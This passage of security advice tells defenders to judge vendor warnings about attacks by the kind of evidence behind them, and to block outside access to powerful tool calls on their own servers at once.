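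Vendors produced most of the evidence of real attacks, and a vendor's warning can be true even if the vendor profits from it. Before buying anything because of a warning, a defender should find out whether it rests on a demonstration, a scan, an attack on a decoy or a named victim, and whether the attack would work on the defender's own servers. If a stranger can already call a powerful tool on one of those servers, the defender should block that access now, whether or not attacks have been reported.
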